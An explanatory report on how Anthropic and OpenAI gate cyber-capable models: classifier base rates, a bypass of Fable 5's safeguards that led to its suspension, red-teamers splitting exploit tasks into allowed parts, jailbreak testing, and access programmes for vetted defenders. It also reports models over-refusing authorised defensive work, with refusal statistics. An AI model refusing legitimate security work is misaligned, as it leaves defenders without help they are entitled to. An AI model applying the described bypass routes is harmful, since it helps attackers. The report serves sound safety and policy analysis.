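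The hand-over also disrupts innocent customers less than an outright refusal, but an attacker can learn from the accompanying notice which requests the classifiers caught. OpenAI warns that, with Astra, safety checks may slow, pause or stop a task. Some of those interruptions come from a separate monitor that checks for unauthorised actions by the model itself.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier makes many mistakes when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

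| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Innocent requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 flags are right, which is slightly less than 1%. In general, if a share *r* of requests is malicious,

share of flags that are right = (*r* × catch rate) / (*r* × catch rate + (1 − *r*) × false-flag rate).

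For half of its flags to be right at the same catch rate, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 innocent requests.

Screening in two stages helps because a larger share of the requests that reach the second classifier are malicious. Suppose the probe picks out 20,000 cyber-related requests, including all 100 malicious ones. A second classifier with the same error rates would then raise 298 flags, of which 99 would be correct, or about a third instead of a hundredth. In practice, it would be hard to keep the second classifier's false-flag rate at 1%, because innocent security work resembles an attack much more closely than a recipe request does.

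The base rate also affects what a developer can fairly do after a flag. Handing one request to Opus 4.8 is a mild response, so a company might accept it even if most flags are wrong. In the first example, closing accounts on the same evidence would punish about a hundred innocent customers for each attacker.

### Where the line runs

After restoring Fable 5 in July following a suspension, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish.

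| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security tools | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, gaining privileges, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Blocked |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Often allowed, but a large share blocked |
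| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, studying malware | Meant to be allowed, with some mistaken blocks |

The web-server exploit is high-risk dual use. Fable's classifiers are meant to block it for everyone because they can't establish who is asking or with whose permission. Prohibited activities are those that Anthropic thinks help attackers far more than defenders, although it acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them.

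Anthropic sets the classifiers to block more than just dangerous requests. This safety margin, as Anthropic calls it, includes much low-risk work and some benign work. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin blocks some legitimate users' requests, but it also means that a minor jailbreak may unlock only a request that Anthropic would have been fairly comfortable allowing.

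The boundary between high-risk and low-risk flaws depends partly on other companies' models. Anthropic wants to stop Fable from finding flaws that no other widely available model can find, but it sees a benefit in letting defenders find the rest. As rival models improve, flaws move from high-risk to low-risk even if Fable doesn't change. This approach limits the risk Fable adds, but not the total help available to attackers.

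OpenAI describes Astra's boundary more generally. The safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from carrying out whole attacks against hardened targets. That description doesn't clearly cover an exploit for a published web-server flaw. Astra would probably still refuse to write one for an ordinary customer, since it refused every task on RemoteExploitBench even with Daybreak Blue access.

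### How the line has moved

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government did so after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

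Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify them, and all the models tested could produce the demonstration. The company concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. The results are good evidence that these answers added little danger, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have got the model to do.

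Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with stricter limits than it had at launch.

With the September release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting all customers search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that users run. The reasoning is that defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program.

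A classifier can easily distinguish work on source code from work on compiled programs, but that distinction only roughly matches users' intentions. Attackers can read the source code of open-source software, and defenders sometimes have to inspect a supplier's program without its source code. Anthropic also treats reverse engineering of malware as benign, although that work starts from a compiled file.

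Anthropic kept the rest of Fable 5.1's safety margin wide because the model is more capable than Fable 5. Yet it places the underlying model in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, which covers models that still depend on people to complete large operations. The new classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but more than Opus 5's.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 kept strong cyber safeguards and organisations could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. The web-server request would therefore still need Mythos 5.2, the more permissive model. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on higher-risk cyber help.

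### Risky accounts and later review

A developer can judge the customer as well as the request. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk, so two people could send the same request and get different answers. OpenAI's monitoring systems also take in more context for those higher-risk users.

An account's full history gives a developer much more evidence than a single flag. If an innocent customer sends 100 requests, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of five or more flags is about 0.34%. An attacker who sends ten malicious requests, each with a 99% chance of being caught, will almost certainly get at least five.

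Yet the base-rate problem remains. If one account in 10,000 belongs to such an attacker, about 34 innocent accounts will reach five flags for every guilty one. The calculation also assumes that false flags are independent, which is unrealistic for security professionals. A classifier that wrongly flags one of a penetration tester's requests is likely to wrongly flag the next, so an honest tester may collect more flags than a careful criminal. A developer therefore needs to check what the customer was doing before closing an account.

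Both companies do some of this review after the model has answered. OpenAI calls its version offline detection and threat disruption, and Anthropic analyses past use for patterns of misuse. Later review can take more time and cover more material than a classifier that must decide during a conversation. But by then the attacker may already have the exploit, and an attacker who loses an account can try to open another.

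These measures can still limit the damage. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

### Keeping the records

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept prompts and outputs from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days so that they could be reviewed later. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule covered every platform offering these models. It mainly affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep no data, since the company already retained consumers' conversations for safety purposes.

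Anthropic said it made the change for safety, because the records help it detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread across many requests, and find and correct false flags. It promised not to train new models on the records, to log every time a person looked at them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases.

A business with confidential code or client documents may be unwilling to let another company store its data for even a month. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, described a plan under which the 30-day copy would remain compulsory, but such customers could hold it in their own cloud systems. On 2 September, TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reported that a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would run automated monitoring in customers' clouds. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic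 softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported that by 23 November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

This is a reasonable compromise for a company worried about leaks from Anthropic. But it may make it harder to investigate an attacker who works through several customers' accounts, because nobody holds all the records. Wherever they are kept, 30 days of records is not enough to reconstruct an operation that lasted for months.

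### Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

So far, the purpose of the web-server request has been explicit. A task is harder for every layer to handle when it reaches the model in pieces that would each be acceptable alone. Exploits, like most software, are made of ordinary parts, and if a developer blocked every part that could contribute to an attack, the model would be of little use for programming.

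Trajectory Labs, one of the companies Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1's safeguards, tried to use the model to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. Its testers spent about 74 hours on the model and sent more than 6,500 requests. Anthropic reports that they never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and that the safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal.

The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged one to be permitted work because the model had found a flaw and fixed it. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that the company's policy allows. Six of these produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers got a working exploit only by using a second, less capable model for the critical steps.

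It is unclear how much Fable contributed to those four exploits. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well without it. A direct test would give the same testers the same tasks and the same amount of time with only the weaker model. Comparing the success rates would show whether Fable's harmless-looking answers added little or gave real uplift despite breaking no rules.

Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that an attacker is twice as likely as an innocent user to send each part of a split task. Given only one part, the chance of an attack is about 1 in 5,000, which is far too low to justify a block. If a classifier could assess ten such parts together and each were independent evidence, the initial odds would rise by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and the chance of an attack would be about 9%.

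So the parts are much more informative together, but the user in this example is still probably innocent. The calculation also assumes that the classifier can identify which ten requests belong together. An ordinary programmer makes thousands of requests a month, and almost any large collection includes some that would look suspicious side by side.

OpenAI says Astra's safeguards are now better at using context from more than one conversation, and Anthropic's stored records serve a similar purpose. Neither company can see what customers ask a competitor's model or a model they run on their own computer. In the four Trajectory Labs cases, another model produced the final steps, so Fable's safeguards could not check them.

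### How well the safeguards resist jailbreaks

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic offered outside researchers rewards for breaking the model's safeguards. The researchers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. An outside company also sent the model harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

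Universal jailbreaks could still be fairly common even if researchers find none in 1,000 hours. Assuming researchers find them at a constant rate, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about three per 1,000 hours. At that limit, attackers who spent 10,000 hours between them would expect to find about 30. The true rate may be far lower, and some attackers are less skilled than the researchers, but a popular model can attract far more than 10,000 hours of effort. AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test before release.

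The other outside tests of Fable 5.1 also found little that would help an attacker. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 24 pieces of vulnerable code and got no working exploits. In a separate test with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, the automated attacker got useful information on two, both dual-use.

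Anthropic also runs its own automated attacker, which can make up to 400 calls to the model. The attacker is told when the safeguards block it and can return to an earlier point to try something else. This resembles a persistent human attacker more closely than a fixed list of questions does. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 did.

These results can't be compared with Astra's 91.5% to decide which model is safer, because OpenAI's figure is the share of selected jailbreak requests that the model refused, while Anthropic's tests mostly examined the model and its classifiers together. OpenAI also reports that Astra is more robust than Sol over longer tasks. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks found in earlier rounds to check that they no longer work, which protects against known techniques but provides less evidence about new ones.

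Outside testers have found jailbreaks in released models, and Anthropic expects them to find more in Fable. Because some matter much more than others, Anthropic has proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
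- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, whatever its other features. Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak at the highest level in either Fable 5 or Fable 5.1.

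The company illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same answer would score 0 today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

By the same logic, the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension looks minor, because other models could already do what it let Fable 5 do. Anthropic therefore has an interest in how governments measure severity. Developing the scale with Amazon, whose researchers reported the bypass, provides some check on that interest.

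## What do the safeguards cost defenders, and who is exempted from them?

When safeguards block harmless security work, defenders are affected most, because they handle malware, exploits and stolen passwords as part of their job. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly address this by vetting defenders and relaxing the safeguards for those they approve.

### Refused defensive work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission, so the researchers treated any refusal as a mistake. They counted answers that deflected the question or gave only generic guidance as refusals too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, a model that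 anyone can download and run, 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so the rates don't describe current products.

The models refused most often where help mattered most. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. An automated agent responding to an intrusion might need help with both hardening and malware analysis. If refusals were independent, it would get both answers only about 37% of the time (0.657 × 0.562). A person can rephrase a refused request or do the work by hand, but an agent may leave the system exposed.

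The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But judging by the published rates, only about 120 conversations contained such words, and they accounted for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. The overall meaning of a request predicted refusals much better than its vocabulary. The models seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to an attack, which a defender can't avoid by choosing milder words.

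Telling the models about the permission didn't help either. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers reworded refused requests to remove the mention, the refusal rate for that group fell to 13.7%. The size of this effect is uncertain, because only about 135 conversations mentioned authorisation and some refused requests might have succeeded on a second try anyway. The study's 50% refusal rate for requests with both offensive words and a claim of authorisation seems to come from only about ten conversations.

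A model that believed every such claim would be easy to deceive, so someone has to check the claim outside the conversation.

### The "safety penalty"

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) of Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, argues that every refusal sends an analyst back to manual work while attackers lose no time. The main example is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused a forensic request during the investigation, and switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response.

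Hugging Face could switch because hosting such models is its business, but Bianco points out that most organisations lack that expertise. Bianco advises them to track how often models refuse and to keep a fallback model that won't refuse. Bianco calls the goal "operational sovereignty", meaning an organisation has the final say over what its own AI may do.

The incident shows that the penalty is real, but not how large it usually is. Bianco also argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders gain little by putting up with the restrictions. If that is right, a prepared defender can use the same models as the attackers, and the penalty is mainly having to prepare. If the gap is still wide, refusals hurt defenders more, but attackers who rely on open-weight models are also worse off. The argument is therefore strongest for small organisations that can't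 run a second model themselves.

OpenAI expected a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, writing two days before the release that it expected the safeguards "to create more friction than we ultimately intend". Fried reported that the company acknowledged the limits would stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work on their own security weaknesses. The safeguards could also interrupt long-running tasks that had no obvious connection with security. If the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If the customer is using Astra through the API, the interface for other software, the task stops. The safeguards are therefore likely to disrupt automated defence systems more than people working in ChatGPT.

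### The developers' replies

Anthropic says it made Fable 5's safeguards broad so it could release the model's other abilities quickly and safely. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Dianne Penn, who leads product management for the company's research, accepted that some legitimate security work would go to the weaker model. The company found that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate for defenders could be much higher. If 4% of all sessions involved security work and the safeguards interrupted every one of them, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

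OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. This is a good answer to the complaint that safer models must be less helpful. But the result covers difficult requests on many subjects, rather than cybersecurity specifically. Astra also refused every task on RemoteExploitBench, even for approved defenders.

Both companies also say they will make the filters more precise. This would help defenders whose requests only look like attacks, but not penetration testers who need a working exploit, because the developer has to know something about the user before allowing that work.

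### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). About 50 organisations took part at first and soon found thousands of serious flaws.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members from over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Many maintain software that other organisations depend on. Anthropic chose members whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers compromised it, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements before getting access.

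SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Withholding the names may protect members from attackers looking for valuable accounts, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether Anthropic followed its own criteria.

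The argument for keeping the group so small was that it gave the owners of the most important software a head start in finding and fixing flaws. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 did, Glasswing's 200 members would be one in a thousand.

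On 9 June, members could upgrade to Mythos 5, which cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 followed in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

Anthropic also shares some of Mythos 5's abilities with customers without giving them direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access poses the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user steer the model. From 21 August, business customers could use Claude Security to scan their code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

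This arrangement makes sense for a company that wants to repair its own software. It is less useful to an incident responder, who needs to ask new questions as the evidence changes. The list of flaws is still sensitive, because someone could submit code that other people run and use the list to look for ways to attack them.

### The June suspension

The launch page for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 now has two notices at the top. The older one announces that Anthropic is suspending access to both models. It concerns the US export controls of 12 June, not a technical fault or a decision by Anthropic that the models were too dangerous.

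Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only spoken evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied but objected that the same standard would stop almost all new releases by leading developers.

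The order also covered Mythos 5, although Anthropic had already lifted that model's cyber safeguards for its users. Vetted defenders therefore lost access to their newest model because of a weakness in the public version. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so Glasswing members could presumably go back to Mythos Preview.

The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June, according to Anthropic, the government approved restoring Mythos 5 to some US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added the second notice, which says that both models are available. Mythos 5 was still restricted, though, and Anthropic was working with the government to restore it to other American and foreign partners.

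### The Cyber Verification Program

Glasswing members were selected, but other defenders can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. It began as a free programme with a single level of access, which reduced the safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet. Since 6 October it has had three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules.

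Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants must also describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, which is quick for an ordinary application, but an organisation that applies after an intrusion has started needs an answer sooner.

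Red Team Access is open only to organisations and also permits authorised penetration testing and exploit development. A company's own red team, the staff who simulate attacks on it, must show that the company has a serious security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team must also provide evidence of its skill, such as professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report. A security firm can qualify with one strong credential, such as a recent credit in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such a credential needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work.

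Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Applicants must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and gives no target time for a decision. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most operators to need only Defense Access.

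Approval covers an organisation's own systems, so a penetration testing firm that wants a working exploit for a client's web server needs a second approval for work on customers' behalf, in addition to Red Team Access. The client may receive finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed, but may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

No tier permits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion or election interference. Anthropic's biology safeguards also stay in place. The programme reduces how much the safeguards hinder approved users, but these users may still meet mistaken refusals.

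Anthropic requires participants to let it retain data, but organisations already exempt from this requirement for Fable or Mythos can keep their exemption for internal work. If an attacker took over one of those accounts, Anthropic would have fewer records to examine.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's pilot programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on vulnerability research, for users who passed the highest level of checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that the wider programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited set of vetted companies and researchers.

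OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access in May. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer classifier blocks for work such as reverse engineering and checking fixes. A small group responsible for critical infrastructure could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration tests and similar work. OpenAI had trained that model mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

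OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had complained of persistent refusals even from the permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in a later OpenAI test. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) covered an update in June. The updated model reproduced 85.6% of the known flaws in the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

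In August, OpenAI reorganised access into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the separate filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but leaves their trained-in refusals, which still block some high-risk work, such as penetration tests of live systems. Red offers models trained for cybersecurity, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Customers without Red access now lack some capability as well as permission, though the specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, isn't better at everything. Sol with Blue access scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws, partly because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports. Sol also did better on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns. Blue may be the better choice for a team that mainly repairs its own code, even if Red is available.

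Every organisation with Red is eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, requires separate approval, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers over the following weeks. OpenAI was also letting more organisations and individual researchers test Astra for defensive work through Blue.

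Applicants to Daybreak may have to give details of their organisation, security skills and planned work. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell their access or pass it on. OpenAI also relies on identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations. Since September, individual users have needed a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login and is hard to defeat with a fake website.

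| Tier | Who can get it | What it unlocks | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Verified individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws | No offensive testing; separate approval for work for clients |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations with evidence of authorised offensive work | Penetration tests, exploit development | Up to 75 users, with background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic |
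| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Testers of the most important infrastructure, after a joint review with the US government | Tests of critical systems, the highest-severity techniques | Up to 25 users, who also need company-managed devices with malware protection |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | General models without the separate cyber filters | The models' trained refusals remain |
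| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Customers with separate approval for advanced work | GPT-5.6-Cyber, for exploit validation and red teaming | Authorised systems only; monitoring |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Red customers at first | Advanced vulnerability research and exploit development | A further approval, in addition to Red's rules |

Google has a similar scheme. Shao reports that its Fairwind Program offers vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

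### Narrow or broad access?

Every access programme favours some organisations over others to some extent. When OpenAI announced its broader programme in April, however, its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the industry's new kingmakers, because a security company's success now depends partly on which models it may use. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

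The first companies OpenAI named were also large. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) included Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and Nvidia in its list. Smaller security firms such as Trail of Bits and Calif received grants from a $10 million fund. A broad programme can admit thousands of people and still help large companies first, because those companies have the staff to apply and the money to run the model.

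A reasonable argument for starting with large organisations is that a fix by the maker of a widely used operating system protects all its users, including small businesses that could never have used Mythos themselves. 50 well-chosen members could therefore protect more people than 5,000 chosen at random. But this argument applies only to flaws in shared software. A town's water company may also have weak passwords, old equipment and badly configured networks, which a fix from Microsoft won't repair.

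Wider access also doesn't guarantee more repairs. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing them. If twice as many organisations search the same open-source project, its volunteer maintainers get more reports without more time to handle them. This is a reason to combine wider access with money for repairs. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million in credits for open-source security, including work on automated fixes, but the credits pay for computing, not maintainers' hours.

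OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits. It has also started a pilot to train state, local and tribal defenders, noting that access is useful only to people who can use it effectively. These measures partly address the complaint about small teams, but it is unclear who will pay after the six months, and American organisations seem to benefit most.

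Both companies also reach smaller defenders through security firms. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme whose members include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. These firms use the models on behalf of their customers, who don't get direct access themselves. A hospital with no security team can benefit without running the model itself. The arrangement also strengthens the established firms, since a new competitor must get the developer's approval before it can offer the same service.

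By November, the two companies' approaches had become more alike. Anthropic, which in April gave Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, now lets a verified individual with a paid subscription apply for defensive use of Mythos. OpenAI, which had argued for broad access, gave GPT-6 Cyber to only a few customers at first. Both now offer older or more closely guarded abilities to many people and newer or more dangerous ones to only a few. They still disagree, largely about how quickly to move abilities from limited to wide release.

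Anthropic and OpenAI still differ in how they treat independent penetration testers. Anthropic offers individuals only Defense Access, which doesn't cover these testers' main work, although a one-person firm might qualify for more with a recent vulnerability credit in its own name. OpenAI accepts individuals for Red as well as Blue. Its policy is fairer to skilled people who work alone, but it loses safeguards that an employer can provide, such as background checks and a manager who approves each test.

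### Stolen and resold accounts

Attackers may also try to steal access from approved organisations. Suppose, using an invented rate, that they succeed against one organisation in 1,000 each year. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 18% (1 − 0.999^200). With 10,000, at least one is almost certain and the expected number is ten. Careful vetting is therefore not enough when access is broad, because the developer has to assume that some accounts will be stolen.

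Several of the controls limit what someone with stolen access could do. Anthropic's Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and replacement of API keys, the codes software uses to log in, at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived keys. If an organisation exceeds its user limit for one of the higher tiers, all its workspaces lose access to that tier until it removes the extra users. Controls on outgoing traffic can keep a model, or a thief using it, from reaching systems outside an approved network.

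These measures are weaker against a customer who passed the checks honestly and later misuses or sells the access, because that customer has the right key and device. OpenAI's ban on resale gives it grounds to close the account, but OpenAI first has to detect the sale through monitoring. That is hard when the developer doesn't know what scope the customer has agreed with each client.

Limiting access to a few organisations lowers this risk but concentrates it in them. Someone who broke into a Glasswing member could gain access to a powerful model and to information about flaws in software that millions of people use. That is a good reason to require stronger security even from the largest organisations, which are the easiest to verify.

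### Governments' part in approving access

The US government tests models and advises on who should have them. In June, it directly decided who could use two of them. Anthropic coordinates with the government in expanding Glasswing. The company has also promised designated agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that the agencies can test both before a broad release.

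When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, it wasn't offering the model to US agencies for their own use. By 16 April, it had given the model to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AISI for evaluation. Governments can now apply to OpenAI for Daybreak Blue through a separate route.

A government can know things that a developer doesn't, such as which companies foreign spies are targeting or whether an applicant has links to a hostile state. It also has more legitimacy than a private company on national security decisions. But defenders need to know the rules. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that US approval of the most advanced models lacked a set process. Anthropic had made a similar complaint in June, when it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent procedure,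 set out in law and based on technical facts.

The lack of clear rules is a particular problem for defenders outside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the June order as an escalation in the use of export controls, and advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A European grid operator can pass Anthropic's checks, secure its devices and train its staff, and still lose the model in an evening because of a US government order. The operator would need a fallback for the same reason Bianco recommends one.

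## What have restricted-access models been used for?

Vetted users have mostly used the restricted models to find software flaws before criminals do. This work is offensive because the models attack the code and often prove a flaw by exploiting it. It is authorised when the users own the software, or when they study public code and report the flaws to its maintainers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published large totals of flaws found, but outsiders have checked only parts of those totals.

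### Project Glasswing's findings

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first 50 or so members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software with Claude Mythos Preview. Several members said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Members checked these results themselves, and Anthropic is withholding most details until users have had time to install the fixes.

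Members also ran into refusals. Cloudflare reported that Mythos Preview came without the extra safeguards of general-release models but still refused to help with some legitimate research. The model could refuse a task or help with it fully, depending on the wording and context of the request.

More is known about Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. By May, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in them and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but lowered the rating of about 31% of those, leaving 1,094 (62.4% of those examined) as high or critical.

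One of the confirmed flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The library's maintainers have since fixed it.

Maintainers agreed with the model's severity ratings less often than the security firms did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings about five months into the project. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Among flaws with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. That means maintainers agreed with between 47% and 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings, depending on how much the two groups of flaws overlapped. The comparable figure for the security firms is 69%, though the samples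 differ. Maintainers may know better than outsiders whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, or they may play down problems in their own work.

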